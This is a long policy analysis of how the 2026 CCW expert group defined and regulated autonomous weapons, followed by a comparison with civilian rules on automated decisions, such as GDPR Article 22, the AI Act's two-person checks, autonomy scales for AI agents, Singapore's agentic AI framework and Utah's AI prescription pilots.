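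A loitering munition with a target class, such as version 4 or Israel's Harpy, is the easiest case and probably the one most delegations had in mind. In den Bosch's recorded understanding is that the definition includes a system that chooses within a category, which describes this weapon almost exactly. No government could plausibly use the arguments about lethality, purpose or components to exclude it.

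A drone locked onto one vehicle falls outside the agreed wording even if it loses its radio link, because the operator determined which vehicle to target. Adding the condition on circumstances that Brazil wanted would not normally change this, since the operator has just seen the vehicle's surroundings.

The result is less certain if the drone can switch targets. Sari describes the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that recognises types of target. If it cannot hit its first target, a policy set by the user determines whether it attacks a secondary one. Like a drone that moves on to the next vehicle, a bomb that looks for another target of the same type determines that target itself. Its user could still claim the exclusion by arguing that someone had determined a specific target before launch. The better reading is that the exclusion covers only the target that a human determined, so a bomb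 permitted to attack others falls outside the exclusion from the moment of launch.

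## What follows from the definition: limits, prohibitions and the 2026 mandate

Paragraph 25 describes a kind of weapon but does not prohibit anything. Version 4 of the radar-hunting munition meets the definition whether it is used over a desert or a city. Governments that want to allow the first use and prohibit the second need rules on where such a weapon may be used, for how long and against which targets. Armed forces mostly set these limits for themselves, and the ICRC (2026) warned in a position paper of a trend towards loosening them.

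Much of the rest of the September 2026 report consists of rules of this kind. The December 2025 draft is a good guide to how they work because it includes several measures that governments removed in the last week of the talks.

### Duties and advice

The December draft by the GGE on LAWS prohibits acts that IHL largely forbids already, such as making civilians the object of an attack. The duties it introduces with "must" are mostly ones that states already have, such as holding individuals accountable. Nearly all the practical limits are introduced with "should", which makes them advice that a government could ignore without breaking any commitment.

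| Measure | December 2025 wording | What it would mean for the radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the types of target | should | radars only |
| Limit the duration | should | forty minutes in the air |
| Limit the area | should | ten kilometres square |
| Limit the number of engagements | should | one, since the munition destroys itself |
| No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | should | it cannot widen its own target profile or search area |
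| Timely deactivation, self-destruction or a similar mechanism | should | a recall signal, or a timer that disarms the warhead |
| Legal review of a new weapon | should, "in addition to their legal obligations" | a review before the army buys it |
| Fresh review after changes that significantly affect identification, selection, engagement or the expected effects | should | a review before an update turns version 3 into version 4 |

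The stated purpose of the first four limits is to let the people responsible anticipate and control the weapon's effects. None of the limits is numerical, so an army could set very loose ones on area and duration, but it could then hardly claim to have anticipated what the munition would meet. The purpose therefore restricts the army more than the list of limits does, and a reviewer would have to judge each case against that purpose.

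Unlike the other limits, a cap on engagements restricts how many times a weapon can repeat an error. Suppose a drone carries twenty small bombs and its software mistakes a common farm vehicle for a military one. Without a cap, it could make the same mistake twenty times in a few minutes, even within an area and a time limit that the commander thought cautious. A cap of one would let somebody look at the result after the drone had destroyed one vehicle.

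Governments dropped the cap from the final report. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, lists it among the safeguards that were in the chair's draft of June 2026 but not in the final report. The limits on targets, duration and area had more support, because the GGE had already recommended them in its 2023 report, for use "when necessary".

The rule on mission parameters also disappeared, which is probably a greater loss. The officers who launch version 4 judge the strike lawful for radars, in one area, for forty minutes. If the software finds no radar and after half an hour starts targeting any truck with an antenna, it is carrying out an attack that nobody assessed. The rule would have protected the judgement people made before the launch, and the December draft mentioned machine learning during a mission as one way a system might undo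 that judgement.

This rule seems to have remained in the text until the last afternoon. On 4 September Turkey was still recording its view that the relevant paragraph did not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within human-authorised parameters, for instance to navigate or protect itself. That reading does not significantly weaken the rule. But the adopted report does not limit a system's power to change its own parameters, as France pointed out a week later.

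The measure on deactivation was weaker from the start because the draft joined its two halves with "and/or". A munition that disarms itself after forty minutes would satisfy it even if nobody could recall the munition before then, so Version 5, which has no radio link, could comply. A timer prevents the weapon from lying armed in a field for years, as many mines do, but it doesn't protect the people on a bus that stops beside the radar in the thirtieth minute.

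The paragraph on reviews of new weapons changed in the opposite direction. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots objected to the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations", pointing out that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already makes such reviews a legal obligation. By 4 September the paragraph used "must", although Turkey, which is not a party to the protocol, insisted that each state had to follow only its own obligations.

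The separate measure on modified weapons was dropped from the text. Parties to the protocol may still have to review a weapon again after modifying it, at least under the ICRC's reading of Article 36. The United States is not a party, but the Pentagon's own 2023 directive already requires most of what the measure would have required. The American delegation said that the group had needed more time to settle when and how states should review modifications.

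### Why governments removed rules they already accepted

One deletion shows the difficulty. Under the December draft, states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, apart from the few they need for training and countermeasures. Probably no government would openly defend buying such weapons, but in den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, he explained that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

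The group's mandate did not settle whether the elements would become a treaty, so no verb suited both outcomes. A rule could therefore fail over its verb even when few people objected to its content.

The dispute over unpredictable weapons was more substantial. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) singled out this prohibition as one that governments had to keep. According to Hankyoreh 21, Israel wanted to drop "anticipated" and keep only "limited", arguing that IHL requires attackers to make a reasonable assessment from the information they have, and that a weapon can be lawful even if they cannot foresee its effects. The United States thought the prohibition duplicated another paragraph, under which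 states may use these weapons only in accordance with international law. Austria replied that the sentence had been in the draft for a long time without objection and fully reflected existing law.

Israel's objection has some basis in the text of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks by means whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires, but does not mention anticipating those effects. In practice the two are hard to separate, because a commander who cannot anticipate what version 4 will strike in a city cannot decide which limits would be enough. The American objection is weaker, because a general duty to obey the law leaves each government to work out what the law means for a weapon that finds its own targets. With the deleted sentence, governments would have agreed on part of the answer. Its removal does not make unpredictable attacks lawful, but it leaves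 critics with less agreed wording to cite.

Four related requirements were also dropped. The ICRC had supported a paragraph requiring these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, but Russia, India and Israel complained that some of these terms were unclear. A representative of the University of Nottingham responded with definitions already familiar in robotics. Traceability, for example, means recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct what happened. Turkey objected that absolute predictability was an unrealistic standard for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for absolute predictability.

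Pakistan was right about that, and the requirement has a practical purpose. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of software that has learned to recognise riflemen by the long object in their hands, and so attacks a civilian holding an umbrella or a crutch. If the weapon keeps no record of what it matched, investigators may never learn why it fired, and the army may use the same software the next day. Governments kept a milder requirement that people can understand the use and expected effects of a weapon in different circumstances. In den Bosch had reworded it because he thought actual understanding was difficult to ensure.

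### Human judgement and control

The December draft put these practical measures under a broader requirement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. The phrase is a compromise between the American preference for "judgement" and the demand for meaningful human control. "Context-appropriate" lets the human role vary, so a sailor supervising a gun that shoots at missiles can do less than an officer attacking vehicles near a town.

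In September 2025, Pakistan offered a useful distinction between human judgement and human control. Judgement covers the legal questions of whether the target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and whether the attackers have taken feasible precautions. Control is the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it, or changing its method or target. Setting a weapon's area and duration of operation in advance is also a form of control.

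In version 4, the planners exercise judgement when they assess the area and the target profile, and control when they set the search limits. The operator also has some control, because they can call off the dive. In version 5, all the control is exercised before launch. Whether that is enough "in context" depends on how much the area could change in forty minutes, and officers could reasonably disagree.

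Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) describes delegations still debating what the phrase meant at that session. The final text changes the word order to "control and human judgement". In the original order, "human" can apply to both nouns. In the new one it may apply only to the second, and Portugal and Pakistan feared that this would leave room for control by a machine. France and Italy each put on record the meaning they wanted to defend later. France told other governments after the adoption that the report reaffirmed that *humans* exercise control, and Italy said that they could do so directly or indirectly.

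Turkey gave the most restrictive reading. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, its delegate said that the references to control and human judgement created no legal standard beyond existing IHL and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Wherever the text used "must", Turkey understood it to reflect only duties that the state in question already had.

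Human control cannot mean constant direct control here, because paragraph 25 covers weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. A duty of constant direct control would prohibit every weapon the definition covers and make most of the other measures pointless. States still disagree about how much people must decide beforehand, and whether anyone outside the armed forces may judge that they decided enough. Russia says human control is important but each state should choose its forms and methods. On that view, a government would have to have a policy on human control but could decide for itself what the policy contains.

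Panama regretted that the report had lost its references to ethics and some of its practical guidance on applying judgement and control. Without that guidance, it is harder to show that a government has fallen short. An inspector can check whether a munition has a time limit, but not whether somebody's judgement was appropriate to the context.

### Two kinds of two-tier rule

Most proposals since about 2022 would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate the others. The ICRC (2026) describes this "two-tier" approach as widely supported and stresses that its aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons. But governments that agree on this approach can still disagree completely about which weapons to prohibit.

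The ICRC's August 2026 working paper would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit, and those that target people. The second prohibition would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents a person. The wording resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty that bans them. The paper would restrict all other autonomous weapons. For example, armed forces could use them only against military objectives by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

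The United States and several partners, including Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, submitted draft articles in 2023 with a different first tier. The articles would prohibit weapons that are already unlawful, for example because they are inherently indiscriminate, and autonomous weapons designed to attack civilians. For other weapons, states would take measures to comply with existing IHL, such as limiting the targets, duration and area of operation where necessary.

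| Weapon or use | ICRC, August 2026 | United States and partners |
|---|---|---|
| Munition that hunts military radars in a desert | permitted, within limits | permitted if its users can comply with IHL |
| The same munition, hunting utility trucks that soldiers have taken over | prohibited | permitted if its users can comply with IHL |
| Sentry gun that selects and shoots people | prohibited | permitted if its users can comply with IHL |
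| Gun that shoots down missiles | permitted, within limits | permitted if its users can comply with IHL |
| Weapon designed to attack civilians | prohibited | prohibited |

The repeated entry in the last column is both the main appeal and the main fault of the American approach. It rules out no lawful attack, and it adjusts automatically if sensors improve, but it adds very little to what the officer deciding about the trucks already had.

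The ICRC says it can hardly imagine realistic combat in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of violations. Its concern covers wounded and surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC adds that armed groups or criminals might obtain such weapons, and that police forces might later acquire them, although human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort.

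A ban seems the better rule until someone can demonstrate that a weapon reliably recognises surrender, because an error would kill a person whom nobody may lawfully attack. A defender of the American position could answer that some places contain no civilians, such as a mined and fenced strip between two armies, but soldiers can surrender there too. The defender could also answer that better sensors may come to recognise surrender. That may prove right, but the weapon would have to recognise it in smoke, at night and from somebody who cannot stand up. Even if a weapon could do this reliably, the proliferation argument for a ban would still apply.

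The restriction to objects that are military by nature is blunter. It excludes objects that are military only because of how they are used, since their status can change before the weapon strikes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. A warship does not change status in this way. The restriction would stop some lawful attacks, such as one on ammunition trucks crossing a desert where a commander might be quite sure that no civilian truck was near. But a reviewer could apply much of it to the target profile before anyone launched the weapon, which is useful for machines that armies may use by the thousand.

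Neither part of the ICRC's proposal would affect many of the older weapons in the earlier sections. Phalanx and Harpy attack objects that are military by nature, and sentry guns that need an order for each shot fall outside the definition. The ban on targeting people would cover the drones that reportedly killed soldiers in a field near Bakhmut, but not a munition that attacks crewed tanks, because its target profile represents a vehicle. A drone that targets motorcycles is harder to classify, since a profile based on the outline of a machine and its rider partly represents a person.

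### The nuclear rule reaches further back

The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 committed the country to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This rule applies whether or not a system selects and engages targets. Britain and France made much the same commitment that year.

"Executing" corresponds roughly to engagement. "Informing" has no counterpart in paragraph 25 and includes work done well before any decision, such as interpreting a satellite's warning of incoming missiles. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Software that passed such a warning straight to a leader, with a recommendation and a few minutes to respond, could largely determine the outcome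 even though it would select no target and launch nothing.

Applying the same rule to conventional weapons would cover much of what the functional approach leaves out. Gospel, Lavender and Maven inform decisions to attack, so an army using them would have to keep a person in each critical step of producing a target list, as well as in approving it. The army could still use the software, but somebody would have to check the telephone records or the image before the software turned them into a score.

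No government has proposed this in Geneva as a general standard, for good reasons. A nuclear decision is extremely rare and belongs to one person, so a state can put people at every critical point leading up to it, but an army at war may attack hundreds of targets a day using data from thousands of sensors. "Critical" is also vague, and would need the kind of test that delegations failed to agree on for the components of a weapon. It looks more practical to require a human to verify only information that could by itself put a person or building on a target list.

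The nuclear rule is less secure than its wording suggests. The 2022 review set the Biden administration's policy, and a later president may replace it. The Political Declaration on military AI contained a similar commitment when the United States first published it in February 2023, but the version that other countries endorsed from that November did not. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention the information behind that decision. A month later, in the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it statutory policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This gives the "executing" part of the rule a basis in law, but the act has no equally broad provision for "informing".

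### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's review conference in November had to decide what to do with the agreed elements. The GGE had recommended that the conference endorse them and decide by consensus on future work. By 4 September more than 70 states supported using the elements as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had joined a statement by Brazil supporting the same step.

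Governments set out their positions at a preparatory meeting a week after the GGE finished, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* contains a transcript. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol and thought another round of deliberation would resolve nothing. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but was open to combining it with political commitments. France said the next mandate could be for negotiations and that it would work towards a mandate everyone could accept.

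Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion. India supported further deliberation and said states could also use it to compare how they were applying the elements at home. It warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked for a "mutually acceptable mandate" without specifying what it would accept. Turkey had already said that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

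The United States wanted several years, more sessions, and subgroups for legal and technical questions. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that it proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement at the conference. Panama, by contrast, doubted that a group without a negotiating mandate was worth its cost, and suggested a maximum of five meeting days if governments repeated the old mandate. It also mentioned Article 8 of the treaty, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol.

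On 21 November the conference gave the experts two years to elaborate an instrument, and left open whether it would be legally binding. "Elaborate" replaced "negotiate", which Russia had refused, but it still commits governments to producing a text. The United States would have put that off for longer, and Russia did not think it necessary. But the text could become a protocol, a political declaration or a mixture, so Austria and Turkey can both take part without giving up their positions. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

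The experts will probably make more progress on reviewing modified weapons and limiting systems that change their own mission parameters than on banning the targeting of people, which faces much more resistance. France and the United States both named the review of modified weapons as unfinished work, and the Pentagon already has a national rule to build on. The limit on systems that change their own mission parameters also has a chance, because even Turkey had found a reading it could accept. On 3 December, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, called for governments to take up the ban on targeting people again. But the CCW still works by consensus, so Russia's objection to any new prohibition would be enough to keep the ban out of a protocol.

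## Civilian rules that single out functions, from automated decisions to AI agents

The experts in Geneva have two years to write rules for weapons that select and attack targets. Civilian lawmakers faced a similar problem earlier. In European data protection law, the key question is whether a person took part in a particular decision. Lawmakers wrote that rule without defining an autonomous machine.

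### Decisions with nobody in them

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

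The rule applies only when a decision is about an individual, involves no human, and has a serious effect. It doesn't cover software that picks somebody's next film, because the choice has little effect, or a doctor who reads a scan with the help of software, because a human makes the decision. The sophistication of the software is irrelevant, so the rule covers a ten-line script that refuses loans just as it covers a neural network that does.

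Companies may automate such decisions if they need to for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In those cases, a human may become involved only after the decision is made, and only if somebody asks. The law firm Bristows' note *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that, outside the exceptions, the EU's Court of Justice reads the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

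The word "solely" is the weak point, because a bank could pay a clerk to press a key after every automatic refusal and then claim that a human had decided. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidance revised in 2018, which requires meaningful oversight, not a token gesture, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidance does not resolve the case of a company that supplies only the number on the clerk's screen.

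### When a credit score is the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a person called OQ in the court papers after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked SCHUFA what data the score was based on. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. The dispute went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself count as an automated decision.

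The CJEU ruled in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), delivered on 7 December, that calculating a person's score is an automated decision under Article 22 if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or end a contract with that person. SCHUFA had argued that calculating the score could not be such a decision, because any harm came from the independent decisions of the companies that used its scores.

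They had two main reasons. First, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loan applicants with an insufficient score "in almost all cases", a passage that Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* singles out as particularly significant. Second, there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. People subject to an automated decision are entitled to meaningful information about its logic, but OQ could not demand that information from SCHUFA, which would have made no decision, and the bank could not supply it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

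Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that a finding of fact is what turned the score into a decision. Suppose three banks buy the same score for the same applicant:

- At the first bank, software refuses everyone below a threshold. The score settles the matter.
- At the second, a loan officer signs each refusal but almost never departs from the score. The score still counts as the decision, despite the signature.
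- At the third, the officer reads payslips, talks to applicants and often lends to people with poor scores. The score is probably just one piece of evidence.

SCHUFA's software does the same thing in all three cases, so the company can't tell from its code whether it is making automated decisions. It has to know how its customers use the score. The judgment also sets no percentage for "strongly", so a bank whose officers depart from the score in one case out of ten would be hard to classify.

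This test is awkward for suppliers but sensible for applicants, who care about what determined the result, not who issued it. It covers software that shapes a decision before a person formally makes it, which the Geneva wording on weapons leaves out. However, the judgment did not make credit scoring illegal. As the National Law Review notes, the Wiesbaden court still had to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

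### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act goes further for one function, remote biometric identification, and specifies how many humans must take part. Such identification means recognising people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* states that such a system "should be defined functionally", so a camera network that searches a crowd for wanted people is covered whichever algorithm it uses. The definition excludes a phone that checks its owner's face, because the phone only confirms a claimed identity.

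Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on a match from such a system unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a station camera flags a traveller as a wanted man, one guard's glance at the screen is not enough to justify stopping him.

The benefit depends on the two reviewers checking the match "separately". Suppose a trained reviewer wrongly accepts one false match in ten. Two reviewers who err independently would let through one in a hundred. If the second simply follows the first's decision, the rate stays at one in ten. A poor photograph can also mislead both of them, even if they never speak. Automation bias, a known problem in targeting, would push them towards the same mistake too.

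The rule also has a large exception. EU or national law can lift the requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, and these are among the most likely uses of the technology.

The AI Act's requirement for two-person checks does not yet apply, so there is no record of how well these checks work under the Act. Biometric Update gave 2 August 2026 as the date on which the Act would generally take effect, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments in the Act's text.

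### One level for the whole agent

Lawmakers can name narrow functions such as credit scoring and face recognition, but a general-purpose agent may read email, write code and make payments within one task. Most attempts to classify agents have started with the agent as a whole.

A hypothetical agent handles a company's bills. It reads incoming invoices, matches them to orders and drafts replies to suppliers. It can pay bills of up to 500 euros on its own, but a bookkeeper must approve anything larger.

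Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify an agent by the role left to its user. They illustrate the levels with a single request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model and its tools the same throughout:

- Level 1, operator: the user plans the research, while the agent suggests search terms and summarises pages on demand.
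- Level 2, collaborator: they divide the work, and the user can edit the plan or take over any part of it.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
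- Level 5, observer: the agent does everything. The user can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

The example supports Feng and colleagues' main claim, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent can operate at level 1 if its developers make it wait for instructions, and a simple one can run unattended. They also separate autonomy from agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

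They propose that independent bodies issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. Adding a new tool could invalidate the certificate. To test an agent, evaluators would first let it work alone, then gradually increase human help until it passed a chosen score. This procedure fits poorly with the claim it is meant to support. An incompetent agent would fail the test without help and earn a low level, even if a company used it without supervision.

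The invoice agent belongs at level 4 because the bookkeeper's role is to approve, although for bills under 500 euros the bookkeeper only observes. If the company raised the limit to 50,000 euros, the agent would still be at level 4, but it could do far more damage before anyone looked. Feng and colleagues recognise a related problem in companies' safety policies. An agent that needs a user's approval to earn money poses similar risks to one that can earn it alone if the approval takes one click, even though the second may look more dangerous. They leave open how to stop users from approving without thinking, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential.

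Other rule writers have adopted the scale anyway. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts companies' in-house agents into risk tiers, uses the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. It traces such scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

A contract that required "no more than level 3" autonomy would have to name the scheme, because schemes define their levels differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, compares the levels of Feng and colleagues with a 2023 scheme by Morris and colleagues that is based on the AI's role. At level 3, the AI is a collaborator in the Morris scheme, while the user is a consultant in the Feng scheme. Both schemes use the term "consultant", but with nearly opposite meanings. Morris and colleagues mean an AI that takes on a substantive role only when a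 human invokes it, while Feng and colleagues mean a human whom a largely self-directed agent asks for advice.

The compendium adds that taxonomies include fully autonomous agents even though none are in operation. Whether any are in operation depends on the definition. Every day, people run coding agents with every approval switched off and only a stop button left, which comes very close to level 5.

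### Four scores instead of one

One way to preserve more information is to score several properties separately. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four:

- Autonomy: how far the system acts without external direction or control. The scale runs from 0 to 5 and adapts the car industry's levels of driving automation.
- Efficacy: how much the system can change its environment, and how consequential that environment is.
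- Goal complexity: whether it pursues one simple aim or can balance many subgoals.
- Generality: how many kinds of task it can handle.

The classification still applies to a whole system in a particular deployment, but it produces a profile. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up four such profiles.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
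| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo, a driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude have the same autonomy score, but AlphaGo can only win a board game, while Claude can operate a computer. A single scale of autonomy would hide that difference. The models in the table are old, but the comparison does not depend on their capabilities. A model's profile also changes with deployment, because the model becomes more consequential when a developer connects it to more tools.

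Kasirzadeh and Gabriel derive a system's efficacy score from a matrix of its causal impact (observation only, constrained, intermediate or comprehensive) and its environment (simulated, mediated or physical). A system with constrained impact in a physical environment scores 3, the same as one with intermediate impact in a mediated environment.

"Mediated" means that the system affects the world only through people who interpret its output or act on it, and "physical" refers to tangible objects. The invoice agent fits neither description, because it moves real money without a human and handles no physical objects. Neither does an agent that deletes a database or signs a contract online. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge that Claude can act more directly through software interfaces, but they place it mainly in the mediated column. This is a serious gap for agents that work through software,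 though a fourth column for live digital systems would probably fix it.

The four scores are also averages over everything a system does. The invoice agent would score about 3 for autonomy, which describes a system that does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical determinations. None of the four scores shows which determinations go to the person.

### Approval by kind of action

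Singapore's government has come closest to answering that. Its minister for digital development launched a framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) expanded the text in May. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains.

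IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of things the agent can do, given its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A coding agent that may search every file but change nothing has some autonomy and a small action-space. IMDA borrows from Feng and colleagues in describing how closely people are involved, but it attaches the requirement for human approval to actions:

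- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in medicine or law
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages or making payments
- atypical behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything else the user wants to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

The classification therefore applies to kinds of action. Dayos, a company that automates office work, applied the idea to its own IT support requests, scoring each type by how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

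| Share of requests | Examples | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | password resets, access requests | the agent, with a check of selected cases every two weeks |
| 30% | repairing a failed connection between systems | the agent diagnoses, an engineer approves the repair |
| 10% | security changes, releasing new software | people only |

The agent would have no single level on this scheme, because it handles password resets almost alone and takes no part in security changes.

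Dayos defines reversibility rather generously, though. Every action in the top row counts as reversible because an engineer can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake. But if the agent resets a password for an impostor, nobody can take back the files that the impostor copied in the meantime. The same action can be harmless or irreversible depending on who asked for it, and the agent may not know who that was.

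Approvals also differ in how much they cover. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, reading files needs no approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, and permission to run a type of command can be permanent for a project. A developer who approves a command for fetching documentation may therefore never see its later uses. Tencent's monitoring can require new approval if a later command looks suspicious, for instance if it fetches the same page and then writes an unexpected file.

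Another of IMDA's cases relies mainly on limits that a person sets in advance. Terminal 3, a data security company in Hong Kong, has an agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, which expense claims it may accept, and the maximum total it may pay. These limits are part of the agent's credentials, which is safer than putting them in its prompt. IMDA generally recommends such controls for riskier actions, because an agent can fail to follow a prompt but cannot use a tool that the system blocks.

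The framework also recognises that human approval can fail, and advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. As with officers who approve targets, few rejections may mean that reviewers are rubber-stamping or that the agent makes few mistakes. Organisations could tell the difference by occasionally adding a deliberately wrong request to the queue.

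Applied to the invoice agent, the schemes give quite different information.

| Scheme | What it classifies | The invoice agent | If the payment limit rises to 50,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | whole agent, by the user's role | level 4 | still level 4 |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | whole system, on four scales | autonomy about 3, efficacy unclear | autonomy about the same, efficacy possibly higher |
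| IMDA | kinds of action | approval needed for payments above 500 euros | no approval for payments that needed it before |

Only the bottom row directly reflects the change. But that approach requires somebody to list the actions and keep the list current, which is harder for an agent that can use any website than for one with six tools.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot in Utah shows how much a regulator can allow when the list of permitted functions is very short. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Practising medicine ordinarily requires a state licence, so the company needed an exemption. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) grants one for twelve months, and only for the services in the company's proposal.

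KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a programme in which patients with mild to moderate acne pay $4.99, answer questions about their health and upload photographs of their face in different lighting. The software analyses the pictures and recommends a treatment from a closed list of medicines that patients apply to the skin. Anything else goes to a clinician. Patients check in weekly, and those who don't improve also go to a clinician.

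What changes during the pilot is the physician's part. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports three stages.

| Function | Patients 1 to 100 | Patients 101 to 500 | Later patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the skin and choose a treatment | AI | AI | AI |
| Authorise the prescription | physician | AI | AI |
| Review it afterwards | not needed | physician, every case | physician, weekly sample |
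| Prescribe anything that isn't topical | clinician | clinician | clinician |

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, gave KSL a slightly different description of the middle stage. He said it covers the next 500 or so patients, which would extend it to about the 600th.

The software performs the same medical task throughout, and only the authorisation moves from a person to the machine. From the 101st patient on, a physician's review can no longer prevent a mistake, only correct it, perhaps after the patient has started using the cream.

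A hundred cases is a small sample for that step. Even if the physicians found no serious errors, the true error rate could be almost 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 500 cases without one, the upper limit would be about 0.6%. Fadul also cites more than 10,000 cases that the company tested beforehand, but those did not involve live patients. The main safeguard is probably the list itself, because the wrong skin cream rarely does lasting harm. The list protects patients less well against a wrong diagnosis. If the software mistook another skin disease for acne, the delay in treating that disease might harm the patient even if the cream did not.

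In Utah's earlier pilot, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, another company's AI handles routine renewals of existing prescriptions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs, for conditions including high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Renewal is the easier function because a clinician has already chosen the drug, but the drugs are more dangerous and the review is longer than in the later pilot. Utah thus seems to have set the human role based on both the function and the possible harm.

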